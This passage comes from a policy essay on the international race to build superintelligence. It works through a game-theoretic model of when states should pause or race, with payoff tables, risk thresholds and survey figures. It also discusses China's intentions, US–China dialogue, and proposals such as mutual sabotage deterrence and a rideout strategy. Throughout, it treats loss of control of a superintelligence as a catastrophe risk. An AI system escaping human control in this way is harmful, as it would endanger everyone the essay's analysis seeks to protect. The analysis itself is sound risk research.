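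- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe is compared with the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. It can be above 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck matters. If it is near 0, the slightest advantage decides the race.
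- The safety level is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a victory by racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both sides. Racing against a state that pauses improves the racer's odds of winning. Four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds, are then possible:

- In Preemption, both states race because each fears a rival's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
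- Trust is a trust game, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the state behind it races to catch up.

#### Equal rivals

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with the 15 percent risk and an uncertainty of 0.1, each has an even chance of winning if both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent (odds of about 4.5 to 1). The table shows what each choice is worth to us on average.

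| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* |
| We race | 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, we do better by pausing when *C* is above 1.59. If the rival races, we do better by pausing only when *C* is above 8.86. Below 1.59, the two states are in Preemption, which here is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a trust game, and above 8.86 each does better by pausing whatever the other does.

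The second threshold is much higher because a unilateral pause cuts our chance of a safe win from 42.5 percent to about 18 percent but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to just over 12. The risk falls so little because, if we pause, the rival will probably win and may lose control of what it builds.

Both thresholds follow from general formulas, in which *r* is the risk that comes with racing, *L* is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *k* is the factor by which a state multiplies its odds when only it races. In the model, *k* = e^(*r*/*σ*), so *k* is 4.48 here. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least *WL*(1 − 1/*k*)/*r* − 1. It should pause against a racing rival if *C* is at least (1 − *r*)*WL*(*k* − 1)/*r* − 1.

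A less complete victory makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because racing then improves the odds by less. If *W* is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

#### A leader and a follower

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Under the formulas, it should pause if its rival does, even if *C* is 0, because racing would add little to its chance of winning and would put the prize at risk. If its rival races, it should still pause once *C* is above about 1.4, and doing so would leave it a 62 percent chance of winning.

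The trailing state has more to gain from taking risks, so it should race even if the leader pauses, unless *C* is above about 3.6. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader is right that its competitor will go ahead anyway, but it should still pause. In this example the leader can slow down because it is ahead, whereas Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to add rules.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

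The model ties the danger of racing to its speed. A state that takes twice the risk multiplies its odds of winning by much more, so changing the risk also changes the speed advantage. The table gives both thresholds for equal rivals, first as Roussel and colleagues calculate them and then with the speed advantage held at 4.5 to 1.

| Risk from racing | Model: rival pauses | Model: rival races | Speed fixed: rival pauses | Speed fixed: rival races |
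|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original model, raising the risk from 5 to 30 percent makes a state less willing to pause against a racing rival, because the rival also becomes much faster. If the rival's speed is held fixed, raising the risk makes the state more willing to pause. Skipping safety work probably saves time, so some link between risk and speed is reasonable, but nobody has measured it. The figures 1.6 and 8.9 are illustrations, and a different assumption about speed could change either of them a lot.

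The pause in the model is also a temporary halt to make development safe, not a lasting ban, and one of the two states still wins afterwards. Two equal rivals that both pause each keep an even chance of the whole prize, so pausing is more attractive than giving up superintelligence would be. In the RAND report, too, a careful country is still developing AGI, only more slowly.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, comes closer to modelling a ban, because nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. In its model, a state that builds alone wins unless it loses control. If the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), the state should prefer a ban that its rival will keep. Here *W* is now the gain from winning and *D* is the harm of catastrophe, both compared with a world without superintelligence. If catastrophe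 is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10 percent is enough. At the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues assume, catastrophe has to be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

The 5.7 isn't directly comparable with their 1.6, because their scale sets losing to the rival at zero. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, 5.7 on the post's scale is about 2.3 on theirs. A lasting ban therefore requires a somewhat greater fear of catastrophe than a pause does, but much less than pausing unilaterally does.

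All these results also depend on how many systems could cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's system. If the loser could still finish a superintelligence, and either system might escape control, a 15 percent risk from each would give a combined risk of about 28 percent. A state that held back alone would then nearly halve the danger. According to the post, both sides might then prefer to pause whatever the other did, if they thought catastrophe likely enough. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to prevent all others will see much less reason to hold back alone.

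### What leaders believe

A government's decision depends on how large its leaders believe the risk is. Suppose they consider catastrophe 100 times as bad as winning is good, and the speed advantage is the same as before. They should then pause if they put the risk above about 1.7 percent when their rival is racing, or above about 0.4 percent when their rival is pausing. Leaders who don't pause must think the risk is smaller, value winning more highly, or not reason this way.

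Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys. Of more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Typical estimates for extinction alone are closer to 5 percent. The researchers know the technology, but they have no past cases to calculate a frequency from, so the 15 percent figure is a judgement.

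They also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. In 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration of concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. By May 2024, 11 countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of these institutes. But this evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and official concern can fall. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 was a response to a model that could help hackers, which is a different danger from loss of control.

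According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both head AI companies, have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. The post also says that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, though its author is unsure how to interpret this.

Leaders may also have personal reasons to value winning. A reader commented below the post that someone in power might hope superintelligence would cure ageing. Such a person could gain decades of life by hurrying, and might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse. Elections can have a similar effect, because a president who loses office in four years may not get credit for preventing a catastrophe.

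Governments can also fear a rival more than they fear the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### Is China racing?

The competitor argument depends on China being likely to build superintelligence if America stops. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that it is far from clear that China is trying to get there first. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to beat the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated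 actors".

Others point to what Chinese companies are doing. Roussel and colleagues describe an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that opposed a ban on superintelligence, arguing that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The article cited a plan by Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, to invest more than $53 billion in work towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

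Alibaba's plan is good evidence that some Chinese developers want to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government aims to win a race. American companies had announced similar ambitions before the US government adopted them. The plan matters for unilateral restraint, because Alibaba would have no obvious reason to stop if the United States did. It matters less for a mutual ban, under which the Chinese government would have to restrain its own companies.

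Public behaviour is also an unreliable guide to secret plans. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while it was expanding its own programme. China may be holding back partly because it lacks advanced chips, and if so, it might race once it had enough. But mistaken fears about a rival have driven arms programmes before, as with the American fear of a German atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

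As they point out, the United States is not acting as if it were in an all-out race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

#### Asking the other side

In 1949 neither the American nor the Soviet government asked whether the other would give up the hydrogen bomb. The AI incident channel and dialogue of September 2026 give the American and Chinese governments a place to ask about superintelligence. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but they may help a future ban mainly by letting each government find out how seriously the other takes loss of control. In a trust game, if a state wants to hold back, it benefits from showing this, for example by reporting its own accidents.

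The major powers may need a shared understanding of AI before they can agree on a treaty. Hatz describes research by Boudreaux and colleagues, which found that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers similarly agree on what would make AI stable. The Soviet Union rejected an earlier American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to a ban that froze AI development while America was ahead.

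The two countries could cooperate on safety without agreeing to a ban. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that countries should share methods for keeping AI under control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A free and effective safety method would probably change what a rival does, even if restraint alone might not. But it could also make the rival more confident about building superintelligence, so it is not a substitute for a limit on development.

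### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed. As Hatz explains, each side's data centres and other essential equipment would be open to attack, so a state that made a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The plan also includes making America more competitive in AI and keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

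Sabotage has some advantages over a ban. It requires no agreement, and it could deter leaders who don't believe in loss of control, since they may still believe that an attack would wreck their project. It could deter them even if it wasn't certain to succeed. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a chance of detection above one-third was enough to deter cheating. The same chance of successful sabotage would be enough here if sabotage left the targeted state no better off than a race would.

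But the threat has to be believable. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Bombing the data centres might, but both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. By then it might be too late, so a government that wanted to be safe would have to strike earlier, on weaker evidence.

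Katzke and Futerman think an attack is more likely than that and treat it as a danger of racing. If a state believes that a rival's superintelligence would destroy its nuclear deterrent, it might see a limited cyber or conventional attack as less risky than waiting. The rival might then escalate. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis over AI to turn into a war.

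Deterrence also requires verification, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage it. Under a treaty, a government that suspects cheating can ask for an inspection, and if it is wrong, it has wasted the inspectors' time. A government that relies on sabotage has to attack or wait, and a mistaken attack could start a war. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches by allowing attacks as a last resort.

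In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI systems and the industries around them more resilient, and develop ways to counter enemy forces that use AI. This strategy does not require China's agreement, and the preparations would be useful whoever developed AGI first. They would help much less if the main danger were a superintelligence that nobody could stop.
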